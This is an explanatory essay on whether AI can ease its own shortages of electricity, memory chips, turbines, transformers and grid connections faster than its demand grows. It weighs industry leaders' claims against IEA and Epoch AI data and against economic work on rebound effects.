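# Will AI relieve its own physical resource bottlenecks faster than it consumes resources?

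## What it would mean for AI to relieve its own resource limits

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on electricity, computer chips, cooling and grid equipment, and the metals needed to make them. Demand for AI is growing fast, several of these supplies are scarce, and AI developers compete for them with each other and with other grid users. Some of the industry's best-known leaders expect AI to save or supply more resources than it uses, by cutting waste elsewhere in the economy and helping scientists find new energy sources and materials. Others add that AI could one day automate the building of power plants and factories. Whether they are right matters for the climate and for electricity bills. It also matters to anyone who forecasts how capable AI will become or hopes to govern it by limiting access to chips, because both depend on how quickly the physical supply can grow.

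### From the chip to the mine

Most of the present growth comes from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that each perform trillions of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), every second. "Compute" means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation done with it. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each answer from the finished model takes roughly 100 trillion FLOP.

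A GPU needs very fast memory beside it, or it idles while data arrives. Operators pack the chips and memory into fridge-sized racks, which give off so much heat that liquid coolant has to run through metal plates against the chips. The coolant carries the heat to water, which releases it outdoors. Less than half of the power used in an AI data centre goes to the chips, according to Ostrovsky. Transformers outside the building reduce the high voltage of the transmission line to a level the site can use, and the line carries power from a plant elsewhere. Nearly all of this equipment contains copper. It also requires aluminium and the special steel in transformer cores, so AI depends on mines and smelters too.

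Suppose one data centre draws 1 gigawatt (GW) around the clock for a year. That is its *power*, the rate at which it uses electricity, and it is about what one nuclear power station supplies. Its *energy* is the total electricity it uses over time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about 0.03 exajoules (EJ), the larger unit that statisticians use for whole economies. An average American household uses around 29,000 watt-hours a day by Ostrovsky's figure, so this data centre uses as much electricity as roughly 830,000 homes. Real sites run somewhat below their full rating, so the actual number would be a little lower.

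If the grid connection can carry only 600 megawatts (MW), or 0.6 GW, the chips that would draw the other 400 MW stand idle, and buying more chips doesn't help. The connection is the *bottleneck*, the input whose shortage currently limits output. Once the operator has enlarged it, another input becomes the bottleneck. Even well-placed observers name different bottlenecks. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, said in July 2025 that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips" (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*). Six months later Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, named memory chips and added that "it'll probably be something else tomorrow" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

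Companies also get around bottlenecks without AI's help. Many that could not get a grid connection soon enough have installed gas turbines on their own sites. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, which Ostrovsky cites as evidence that gas power can be built quickly when the buyer is willing to pay.

### What the industry's leaders have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at a Bloomberg event during the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that future AI would use far more power than people expected, and that "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough" (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*, 2024). Altman said the breakthrough could be nuclear fusion, which no power plant yet uses to supply electricity, or radically cheaper solar power with storage (Fortune, 2024). He was describing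 what AI needs, and the remedy he drew from it was more investment in fusion.

Schmidt went further at an energy summit in Washington on 1 October 2024, when asked whether the country could meet AI's energy needs without missing its conservation targets. He said that better batteries and power lines would help, but that AI's growth would swamp them. He added that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because nobody had organised to do it, so he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", as TechSpot reported. He did not say how or when AI would solve it. A later article, *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (Schmidt, 2026), called for data centres to be built next to their own power sources, which requires construction crews and turbines but no discovery by an AI system.

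Hassabis made the fullest version of the claim at DeepMind's London headquarters in March 2025, when he called AI's reputation for high energy use a "misnomer". He argued that training a model takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and that the trained model then takes little compute to run and can spread widely. Because some models will help with climate science and materials design, he expected the energy AI uses to be "very small compared to the amount of savings they're going to make". UKTN's *High energy consumption of AI is 'misnomer', says DeepMind's Demis Hassabis* has the full passage.

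The first step is weaker than it sounds. The final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures, and much of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Companies also keep training successors to their existing models. Running a model takes little energy per answer, but AI agents, which work through long tasks on a user's behalf, take in and produce more text than a chatbot and use substantially more energy.

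In 2026 Hassabis put more weight on discovery. In a January interview with CNBC, he said that the AI problem comes down to an energy problem and called a room-temperature superconductor a pet project, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google Overtook ChatGPT with Gemini; Is Superconductor Next?*. (A superconductor carries current without resistance; known ones work only when very cold or under extreme pressure.) At Davos that month, he said he hoped that within ten to fifteen years AI would have helped with new materials, fusion, solar power or batteries, "some way of solving the energy crisis", according to Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026). In April he said on the 20VC podcast (*DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, 2026) that in the medium to long run AI would "more than pay for itself in terms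 of energy costs", and that national grids could probably become 30 to 40 percent more efficient, according to the automatic transcript on Versolexis.

That range for grids is the only number for savings in any of these statements, and Hassabis did not say what it measures. It could mean less electricity lost in the wires, less fuel burnt, or more customers served by the same equipment, which are very different achievements.

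All three men have a financial or professional stake in the answer. Altman put $375 million into the fusion company Helion in 2021, and Helion has since agreed to supply Microsoft, OpenAI's large backer, as Reuters noted. Schmidt co-founded and chairs Bolt, which develops data-centre sites and their power supply, and he funds the think tank that held the 2024 summit, according to the newsletter Disconnect. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reported. The idea also has supporters without such stakes. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, argues more mildly in RNZ's *AI could drive advances that solve the problems it brings* (2026) that AI's ability to work through large amounts of data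 could help improve the technologies for generating and storing power.

### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, attacked Schmidt's bet in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*. He argues that the benefits are nearly all promises, with no probability or date attached. The increase in power use is much easier to foresee, because the industry's main way of improving models is to make them larger, and larger models use more power. Marcus also objects that a few billionaires and companies would make the bet on behalf of everyone, without independent scientists first estimating the odds.

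Hassabis has since conceded part of this. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he said the industry should demonstrate benefits and stop talking about them hypothetically. He said there should be twenty successes like AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, but there are not. He also said he would worry much more about climate and energy if nothing like AI were on the way.

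Marcus's more damaging objection is that Schmidt spoke of AI as one thing. Marcus argues that language models consume most of the power, while the systems likely to help with the climate are smaller and more specialised. One of his reasons, that language models could not reason reliably through river-crossing puzzles, is out of date, because they now reason far better. But the distinction holds up fairly well. Hassabis himself describes AlphaFold as a specialised system, and Ostrovsky, writing in 2026, expects many of the possible savings in heating, cooling and grid management to come from traditional machine learning, while allowing that language models show promise in speeding up science.

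If that is right, a good part of the savings would be available without most of the consumption, so it would be a mistake to count that part as offsetting the consumption. Marcus suggests moving money from chatbots to special-purpose climate tools, an option Schmidt leaves out when he presents a choice between betting on AI and constraining it.

### Three questions in one claim

The claim that "AI will pay for itself in energy" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

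1. Does AI save more energy than it uses?
2. Does AI loosen the particular shortages that slow its own growth?
3. Does supply, with AI's help, grow faster than AI's demand?

The first question is about AI's *net energy effect*, measured in terawatt-hours, which is the energy AI uses plus the energy it causes others to use, minus the energy its applications save. When Hassabis compared AI's consumption with its savings in his London remarks, he was predicting that this effect would be negative. The second question is about shortages, which are measured in other units, such as transformers delivered, memory chips shipped, or megawatts available at a given site by a given month. Here the important quantity is often *lead time*, the wait between ordering or proposing equipment or a plant and having it in operation. The third question compares two rates of growth, so a single large saving is not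 enough to answer it.

A hypothetical case shows how the first two differ. Suppose a company runs the 1 GW data centre described above, using 8.76 TWh a year, and its software plans better routes for delivery trucks, which then burn 3 billion fewer litres of petrol a year. A litre holds about 9 kilowatt-hours, so the trucks save about 27 TWh, three times what the data centre uses. This comparison slightly favours the company, because a gas plant burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity it makes. Counted in fuel, the data centre uses roughly 17.5 TWh, and the world still saves more than 9 TWh a year overall.

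The same company wants to open a second site of the same size. It needs ten large transformers, each able to carry 100 MW, but the factory has delivered only six, so the site can draw 600 MW. The petrol saved by the trucks does not speed up transformer production, so the company waits as long for the other four as it would have with no savings. The delay even improves its energy accounts, because a site running at 600 MW uses 3.5 TWh a year less than one running at full power.

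A defender of the claim could answer that money saved on petrol can be spent on other things. Cheaper deliveries leave customers with more money, and some of it may end up financing a transformer factory, but that factory would take time to build. To relieve the transformer shortage directly, AI would have to do something like help engineers design a transformer that uses less of a scarce steel, or help factories make more transformers.

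A measure can also relieve a power shortage while saving almost no energy. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 percent, by partly shutting down when demand on the grid peaks, the American grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity. That relief would be enormous, though Ostrovsky warns that the technical obstacles are serious and that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. On-site gas turbines are a cruder example, since they get a data centre running sooner without saving any energy.

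On the most generous reading of Hassabis's figure for the grid, better management frees another 35 percent of American electricity overnight, and all of it goes to AI. If AI now uses 4 percent, in line with Ostrovsky's "few percent", it could then grow almost tenfold. But the power that data centres require has been doubling roughly every year, and at that pace they would use up this one-time gain in a little over three years.

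Some discoveries, such as fusion or a new superconductor, would take ten to fifteen years to arrive. If AI's power demand doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. AI drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, so it would then need tens of thousands of gigawatts, several times the average output of all the world's power plants today. AI's growth will therefore have to slow well before these discoveries arrive, unless AI first transforms the speed of construction, as in the proposed "industrial explosion", where AI and robots replace human labour in building power plants and factories.

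## How fast AI's resource use is growing and which inputs are short

Published growth rates for AI-related electricity demand range from a doubling every five years to a doubling every ten months. The rates differ because they measure different things, from all the world's data centres combined to only the largest one.

### From the whole sector to a single site

The broadest measurements come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its special report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) puts the growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 17 percent overall and 50 percent for AI-focused data centres, which are built mainly around chips for training and running AI models. Total electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In the agency's central projection, data centres' electricity use rises from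 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity, and use in AI-focused data centres roughly triples to 465 TWh.

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre (a single building or campus) has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a collection of research based on satellite images and permits.

A quantity growing at a rate of *g* per year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 17 percent, that is 0.693 / 0.157, or 4.4 years.

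| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All electricity, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |
| All data centres, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| All data centres, projected 2025–2030 | 14% | 5.2 years |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| AI-focused data centres, projected 2025–2030 | 25% | 3.2 years |
| Largest single AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 130% | 10 months |

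The sector grows more slowly than its AI segment because most data centres still do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. A tripling to 465 TWh implies that AI-focused centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, under a third of the total, but they accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh the sector added that year. Electricity use at the remaining data centres grew by only about 6 percent.

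The power capacity of the largest single site is growing faster still, partly because companies are concentrating their chips at fewer, larger sites. If a company builds one 1 GW campus instead of ten 100 MW sites, the largest site's capacity rises tenfold but total consumption stays the same. The ten-month figure is therefore a good guide to the strain on a local grid but a poor one to AI's total use. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

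That growth may already be slowing. The biggest site on Epoch AI's list of projects under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Going from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW in eighteen months means doubling in about sixteen months, compared with ten before. But Epoch AI lists a planned site only after construction has started, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a bigger one could still be operating by then.

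Computing capacity at the largest site is growing faster than power. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, while power grows 2.3-fold. Computing capacity per unit of power therefore rises about 43 percent a year, close to the 40 percent annual improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency.

Capacity also differs from consumption. Worldwide, AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At full capacity for a year, they would use about 260 TWh, well above the 150 TWh implied by the IEA's figures. Idle time and maintenance explain much of the gap, since Epoch AI notes that sites typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average. Much of that capacity also came online late in the year, so it drew power for only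 part of the year.

Epoch AI reports that the power needed to train leading models doubles every year, but the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by half in 2025. Read generously, Hassabis's remark about grids implies a one-time gain of 35 percent of American electricity. AI's growth would use that up in a little over three years at the faster rate and about five and a half at the slower one.

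Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 percent in 2025, but the IEA projects growth of only about 25 percent a year from then on. If the 2025 rate continued, these centres would use over 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than the 950 TWh the agency projects for the entire sector. Spencer and Singh explain that their model starts from expected shipments of servers, and that shortages make faster near-term growth unlikely despite booming investment. The projection therefore depends as much on what suppliers can deliver as on what customers want. If AI helped to remove the shortages, consumption would probably be higher than projected, and the agency considers that possible after 2030.

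### Equipment that takes years to make

*High-bandwidth memory* is the fast memory, made of stacked chips, that GPUs need beside them. According to Spencer and Singh, leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte also takes three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and manufacturers' inventories shrank from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'.

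Three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, control well over 90 percent of the market for DRAM, the type of memory used in these stacks, according to Tom's Hardware. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. Analysts expect supply to meet only about 60 percent of demand for high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2027, according to TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. The three companies have already committed all of their 2027 output, according to unnamed industry sources cited by the trade publication DigiTimes and recounted in *DRAM Shortage Looms as Major Memory Makers Reportedly Sell Out 2027 Capacity*. Spending on new factories will therefore ease the shortage only after about two years. Until then, a buyer who spends more mostly takes memory away from another buyer. Engineers could help sooner by designing models and chips that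 need less memory.

Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. A fixed number of gigawatts a year produces a falling growth rate. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, AI capacity could reach about 55 GW a year later and 80 GW the year after that, so growth of 83 percent would give way to growth of 45 percent. (Cooling equipment would add somewhat to both years, and retired servers would subtract.)

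*Advanced packaging* is the last stage of chip production. It joins the processor and its memory in one housing, which also distributes power and removes heat. Packaging capacity limited the supply of high-end chips in 2025, and memory later became a limit as well. A packaging line skips most of the steps needed to make transistors, so it should take no longer to set up than a chip factory, which takes two years. Adding packaging capacity depends mainly on money and manufacturing skill.

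*Gas turbines* burn gas to drive a generator. Utilities want them for new power stations, and data-centre developers for their own sites. Orders rose 70 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. Spencer and Singh put the wait for a new turbine at around five years. Penrod's *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy gave the wait as three years or more in August 2026, with a backlog near 70 GW and 15 GW of new orders in a single quarter. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

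High prices bring more turbines. The big three manufacturers are expanding, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). But a manufacturer that expands for a short boom is left with an empty factory, so how much it expands depends on how long it expects the orders to last. Siemens Energy's executives think demand could stay high through 2035, partly because industries other than AI also want turbines, according to Penrod's *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (2026).

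To avoid waiting, some developers buy engines from retired aircraft and convert them into generators. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy estimates that a data centre powered this way can open in about two years. Musk's xAI has installed eight of these generators in Mississippi. Liu (2026) described the practice for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* ("America's AI build-out hits a power bottleneck").

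Buyers wait two to three years for electrical transformers. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer output by 50 percent by 2030, or about 11 percent a year. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to grow more than twice as fast. AI takes only part of the world's transformers, so supply needn't grow as fast as AI's demand. But if manufacturers expand by no more than 11 percent a year, AI's growth has to come partly at the expense of other customers. Spending more raises output only slowly, because manufacturers build large transformers mostly to order and need experienced workers.

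### Connections, metals and consent

A *grid connection* includes both the cables and substations and the right to draw a certain amount of power. Before granting a connection, the grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the load. Spencer and Singh report that the wait is five to ten years in many places.

The queue of power requests overstates real demand. In Texas, requests from large users grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, although the state has never used more than 85 GW at once. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the earlier queue. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only a quarter of the proposed total will be used. If data centres still make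 up three-quarters of the Texas queue, applying that discount to them leaves about 43 GW, which is still half of the state's record demand.

Changing how grid connections are approved shortens this wait more than spending money does, and some of the changes cost very little. Grid operators can demand larger deposits, which drives out speculative requests, and connect projects in the order they are ready. They can also offer an earlier connection to a data centre that agrees to cut its use when the grid is under strain. That would make available the spare 76 GW that Ostrovsky mentions.

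A connection often has to wait for a new transmission line. *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*, Data Center Frontier's article on the agency's 2025 study, puts the wait for new grid connections at four to eight years in the United States and parts of Europe. Planning and permits take up much of that time. American utilities also "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" after some 25 years of nearly flat demand, the grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune.

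*Metals* are a less immediate constraint than the equipment that contains them. The current problem is with the specialised minerals used in power electronics and batteries, which come from a few producers, chiefly in China, and are now subject to trade restrictions. An export licence could release these minerals within weeks, whereas a new mine takes many years to open. Chip factories have a similar problem with helium, which cools and protects their machines and has no substitute in the most advanced production. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026, and chipmakers have since relied on stocks and other suppliers.

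*Local consent* has no set lead time, because a community that refuses may never change its mind. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion. Between January and October 2026, developers cancelled or significantly delayed 86 projects, and Goldman Sachs linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. On 3 November, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026).

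Residents worry about their electricity bills, among other things, and they have some reason to. Arshad cites a study in which Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices in the southern San Francisco Bay Area by nearly 20 percent in 2025. Across the four grids they studied, data centres paid only 38 percent of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused. Developers could remove part of the objection by paying the rest, about $5 billion for that year, which is small next to what they spend on chips. It is hard to know whether that would have changed many votes.

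Water is a local shortage and not a worldwide one. Cooling can use a lot of it in places that have little to spare.

### Which shortage binds now

In October, *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026) described a Goldman Sachs report that considers electricity the main bottleneck. "Power is probably the forever bottleneck", says Jason Tofsky, who heads the bank's digital infrastructure investment banking, in the report. The bank notes that American power plants and storage projects typically take about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation. Some 2,600 GW of these projects are waiting for a connection, more than twice the country's existing capacity, though many will never be built.

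In May, Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy (2026) argued in *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* that the bottlenecks are power, the grid, high-voltage components, cooling and related services. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, they argued that chip designers, memory manufacturers and chip factories "represent none of the physical bottlenecks". That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise in memory prices. The paper came from the Goldman division that manages over $625 billion in alternative assets, and it encouraged investors to look beyond chips towards power and cooling, so the bank is hardly neutral.

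The most quoted comparison comes from Howden, an insurance broker, which calculates that since 2000 power to American data centres has grown by an average of 19 percent a year and grid capacity by 2 percent. Arshad's article therefore describes data-centre use as growing ten times faster than the system that supplies it. That ratio exaggerates how far the grid has fallen behind, because the two percentages apply to very different amounts. Data centres took about 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, and 19 percent of 5 percent is roughly 1 percent of the grid, so their growth that year needed about half of what the grid added. The pressure is still real and increases every year. If both rates continued, data centres would need all of the grid's annual growth by around 2030.

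Liu cites a more pessimistic near-term forecast from Morgan Stanley, whose analysts expect American data centres to need 97 GW by 2028 and to fall 70 GW short. Counting on-site gas generators, fuel cells and nuclear plants reduces the expected shortfall to 33 GW.

Spencer and Singh also list grid connections and turbines among the obstacles, but they describe memory as "a binding constraint on the rate of AI server production". Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe.

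Costs give that view some support. The IEA estimates that a leading AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. Building a nuclear plant for every data centre would therefore add only 10 to 20 percent to a developer's bill. Delay can cost more. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has put the revenue lost when a 1 GW site opens one quarter late at about $10 billion. He sells the chips and wants them installed quickly, but even a fraction of that sum would explain why developers accept inefficient aircraft engines. AI companies can outbid nearly anyone for power where it is for sale, but they can't so easily buy an earlier place in a regulated queue or a county's approval.

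Part of the disagreement over whether memory or power is the tighter limit is about geography. Every AI server needs memory, so memory limits how many the whole world can add in a year. Power limits where operators can switch them on, and operators facing a long queue for power in Virginia can still build in the Gulf or Malaysia. Memory stocks fell to three weeks' supply. If power were the tighter limit worldwide, finished chips would probably have piled up and memory would have become cheaper. Memory therefore probably limits worldwide growth until late 2027, though power already does at many American sites. After that, power may well become the tighter limit everywhere, because a turbine reserved in mid-2026 won't arrive until 2031.

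### Why bottlenecks move

Suppose that in one year suppliers can deliver enough memory for 25 GW of new servers, transformers for 22 GW and grid connections for 20 GW. AI companies can then add only 20 GW. If faster work by regulators increases the available connections by 50%, to 30 GW, new capacity rises by only 10%, to 22 GW, because there aren't enough transformers for more. Adding transformers would raise it to at most 25 GW, the limit set by the memory supply.

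Getting around one shortage can create another. Developers who lacked a grid connection ordered gas turbines, which helped lengthen the wait for turbines to about five years. That is as long as the wait for a grid connection in many places, and the IEA now doubts that generating power on site is a faster route for data centres at scale. Some developers have turned to retired aircraft engines to generate power instead, but airlines retire a limited number each year.

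Companies can shorten the total delay by tackling shortages at the same time instead of one after another. A memory factory takes two years to build, and a turbine takes five years to arrive. A company that invests in both today waits five years, but one that orders the turbine only after the memory has arrived waits seven. Suppliers still have a reason to hold back on investment, because a new factory will sell less than planned if its customers are short of another input when it opens.

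AI would therefore have to ease the shortage of whichever input is scarcest at the time, and then of the next one. A model that did the same work with half the memory would be very valuable in 2027, when the memory companies have nothing left to sell, but it would not get a data centre built in a county that has voted against one.

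## Whether efficiency gains reduce AI's total energy use

Using less of a scarce input is often quicker than producing more of it. According to the IEA, the energy an AI system needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, faster than any earlier efficiency gain in the history of energy. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century about why efficiency gains so often fail to reduce total energy use.

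### Jevons's coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's cheap coal would run out. Some of his contemporaries hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last longer. Jevons answered that efficiency made coal more profitable to burn, so people would burn more of it. In one of his examples, Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, but their total coal use rose tenfold, so they must have been making over thirty times as much iron. Cheaper smelting can't explain all of that growth, because railways and shipyards needed a lot of iron in those years anyway.

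The argument that efficiency gains can increase total energy use returned after the oil shocks of the 1970s. In 1980 Daniel Khazzoom objected to forecasts of the energy savings from household appliance efficiency standards, because a family whose heater costs less to run may heat more rooms. Leonard Brookes argued that across a whole economy, using energy more efficiently raises productivity, and the resulting growth increases demand for energy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this the Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and showed that standard models of economic growth can produce this result, especially when firms can easily substitute energy for labour and machines.

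The *rebound effect* is the part of an expected energy saving that disappears because cheaper use leads to more use. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) illustrate its parts with fuel-efficient cars in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*. A driver whose new car burns less petrol may drive further (direct rebound) or spend the savings on other things that take energy to make (indirect rebound). If enough drivers buy less petrol, its price drops and other people burn more (macroeconomic rebound). Together these make up the economy-wide rebound. When it exceeds 100 percent, the efficiency gain increases total consumption, as Jevons argued about coal. Economists call this *backfire*.

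### When extra use outweighs the saving

Suppose an AI system uses energy *e* per task and customers order *N* tasks, so that total energy is *E* = *e* × *N*. Suppose also that the price of a task follows its energy, so that halving *e* halves the price. Demand has a constant *price elasticity* *s*, which means that use rises by *s* percent when the price falls by one percent. *N* is then proportional to *e*^(−*s*), and multiplying by *e* gives the rule:

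*E* is proportional to *e*^(1 − *s*)

Total energy falls along with energy per task only if *s* is below 1. For a tenfold efficiency gain, which would save 90 percent if use stayed the same, the rule gives these results:

| Elasticity *s* | Number of tasks | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls 68% | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | rises to 3.2 times | 340% |

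For a very small efficiency gain, the rebound percentage equals the elasticity. At *s* = 0.5, rebound cancels half the expected saving from a 1 percent improvement, but only about a quarter of the saving from a tenfold improvement. Rebound percentages from studies of modest improvements therefore don't apply directly to AI, where the improvements are much larger.

The assumption that price follows energy use also doesn't always hold, because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. A leading AI data centre costs about $45,000 per kilowatt, or $9,000 a year over five years, while the electricity to run a kilowatt all year costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A cooling system that halved the electricity bill would therefore reduce the cost of a task by less than 4 percent, which few customers would notice. Faster software, however, lets the same chips finish more tasks, so the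 chip cost per task falls along with the energy use. Most of AI's recent efficiency gains have come from better software and better chips.

### Rebound outside computing

Studies of households and cars mostly find a partial direct rebound. In a 2009 review, Steve Sorrell, John Dimitropoulos and Matt Sommerville put it at roughly 10 to 30 percent for both driving and home heating in rich countries. Researchers usually estimate it from how much people drive or heat their homes when fuel prices change, assuming that people respond to greater efficiency as they would to cheaper fuel. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender applied this method to data on American states from 1966 to 2001 and estimated a rebound of about 5 percent in the short run and 22 percent in the long run. Manuel Frondel and colleagues estimated a much higher range, 57 to 67 percent, from the travel diaries of German households.

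The direct effect is usually modest, partly because driving takes time and a house needs only so much heat. Economy-wide estimates are larger because they add the other channels. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 of these estimates. Twenty-one came from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how producers and consumers throughout an economy adjust to one another's prices. Modelers typically run the model, make energy 5 or 10 percent more productive, run it again, and compare the two results. The average rebound was 58 percent. It was 65 percent for improvements by producers and 55 percent for those by households. Single estimates include 49 percent for household transport in Germany and 44 percent for efficient home lighting in Iran.

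The estimates behind those averages ranged from about 12 percent to over 200 percent as the modellers varied their assumptions. One model of Scotland produced backfire, at over 130 percent, while a model of the whole United Kingdom gave about 30 percent. The difference was largely because Scotland exports so much electricity. The results also depend heavily on how easily firms can substitute energy for other inputs, which also mattered in Saunders's work and which nobody has measured well.

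The other twelve studies used different methods, and their rebound estimates averaged 71 percent. A model of the world economy based on historical data, which Brockway and colleagues consider one of the most informative, estimated rebound at 52 percent by 2030. A statistical analysis of American energy use from 1973 to 2016 found that rebound eliminated the whole saving after about four years. The reviewers conclude that rebound may erode more than half of expected savings. That seems fair for ordinary efficiency gains, though the methods are too different for the exact averages to be very meaningful.

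Lighting is closer to AI in scale. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the price of a unit of light in Britain fell to less than a three-thousandth of its original level, while use per person rose about 6,500-fold. If the lower price explained all of that increase, the elasticity would be 1.1, just enough for backfire. But the average Briton was also fifteen times richer in 2000. If people spend on light in proportion to their income, cheaper light accounts for only about a 430-fold increase, and the elasticity drops to 0.76. Lighting certainly used more energy in 2000 than in 1800, but whether better lamps caused the increase depends on an assumption about income that is hard to check.

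### When data centres' electricity use stood still

Computing is the best counterexample to Jevons. In a study published in *Science* and summarised in Koomey (2020), *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, Koomey, Eric Masanet and three other researchers estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6 percent. Over the same years, the number of compute instances (virtual computers, many of which can share one physical machine) grew 6.5-fold, internet traffic through data centres grew elevenfold and storage capacity grew 26-fold. Without efficiency gains, the 6.5-fold increase in compute instances would have raised electricity use to about 1,260 TWh.

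Most of this came from sharing machines. In 2010 companies often gave each program its own server, which sat idle for much of the day. By 2018 operators were packing programs together, many of them in large cloud data centres, and needed a fifth as many servers for each workload. The world's stock of servers grew by only 30 percent. Operators also cut the energy used for cooling and power conversion. The standard measure of this overhead, *power usage effectiveness*, fell by 25 percent. It is the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. Those two changes are nearly enough to explain the plateau, since 1.3 times as many servers multiplied by 0.75 for the lower overhead gives 0.98 times the original energy use. Servers also did more calculations per unit of energy, and storage drives used almost ten times less energy per terabyte.

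The largest data centre operators have little overhead left to cut. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that their power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, has levelled off near 1.1. The lowest possible value is 1.0, so eliminating all overhead would reduce their energy use by only about 9 percent. Older sites still run at 1.5 to 2.0 and could save more, but AI companies are mostly building new ones.

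Operators have more room to improve how fully they use their chips. S&P Global (2026) puts GPU utilisation at 30 to 40 percent and thinks it could approach the 70 to 80 percent that operators aim for on well-managed ordinary servers. That would roughly double the work each chip does, but energy use per task would fall by less than half because busy chips draw more power than idle ones. Even if it did halve, AI growth at the 2025 rate would offset the saving in less than two years.

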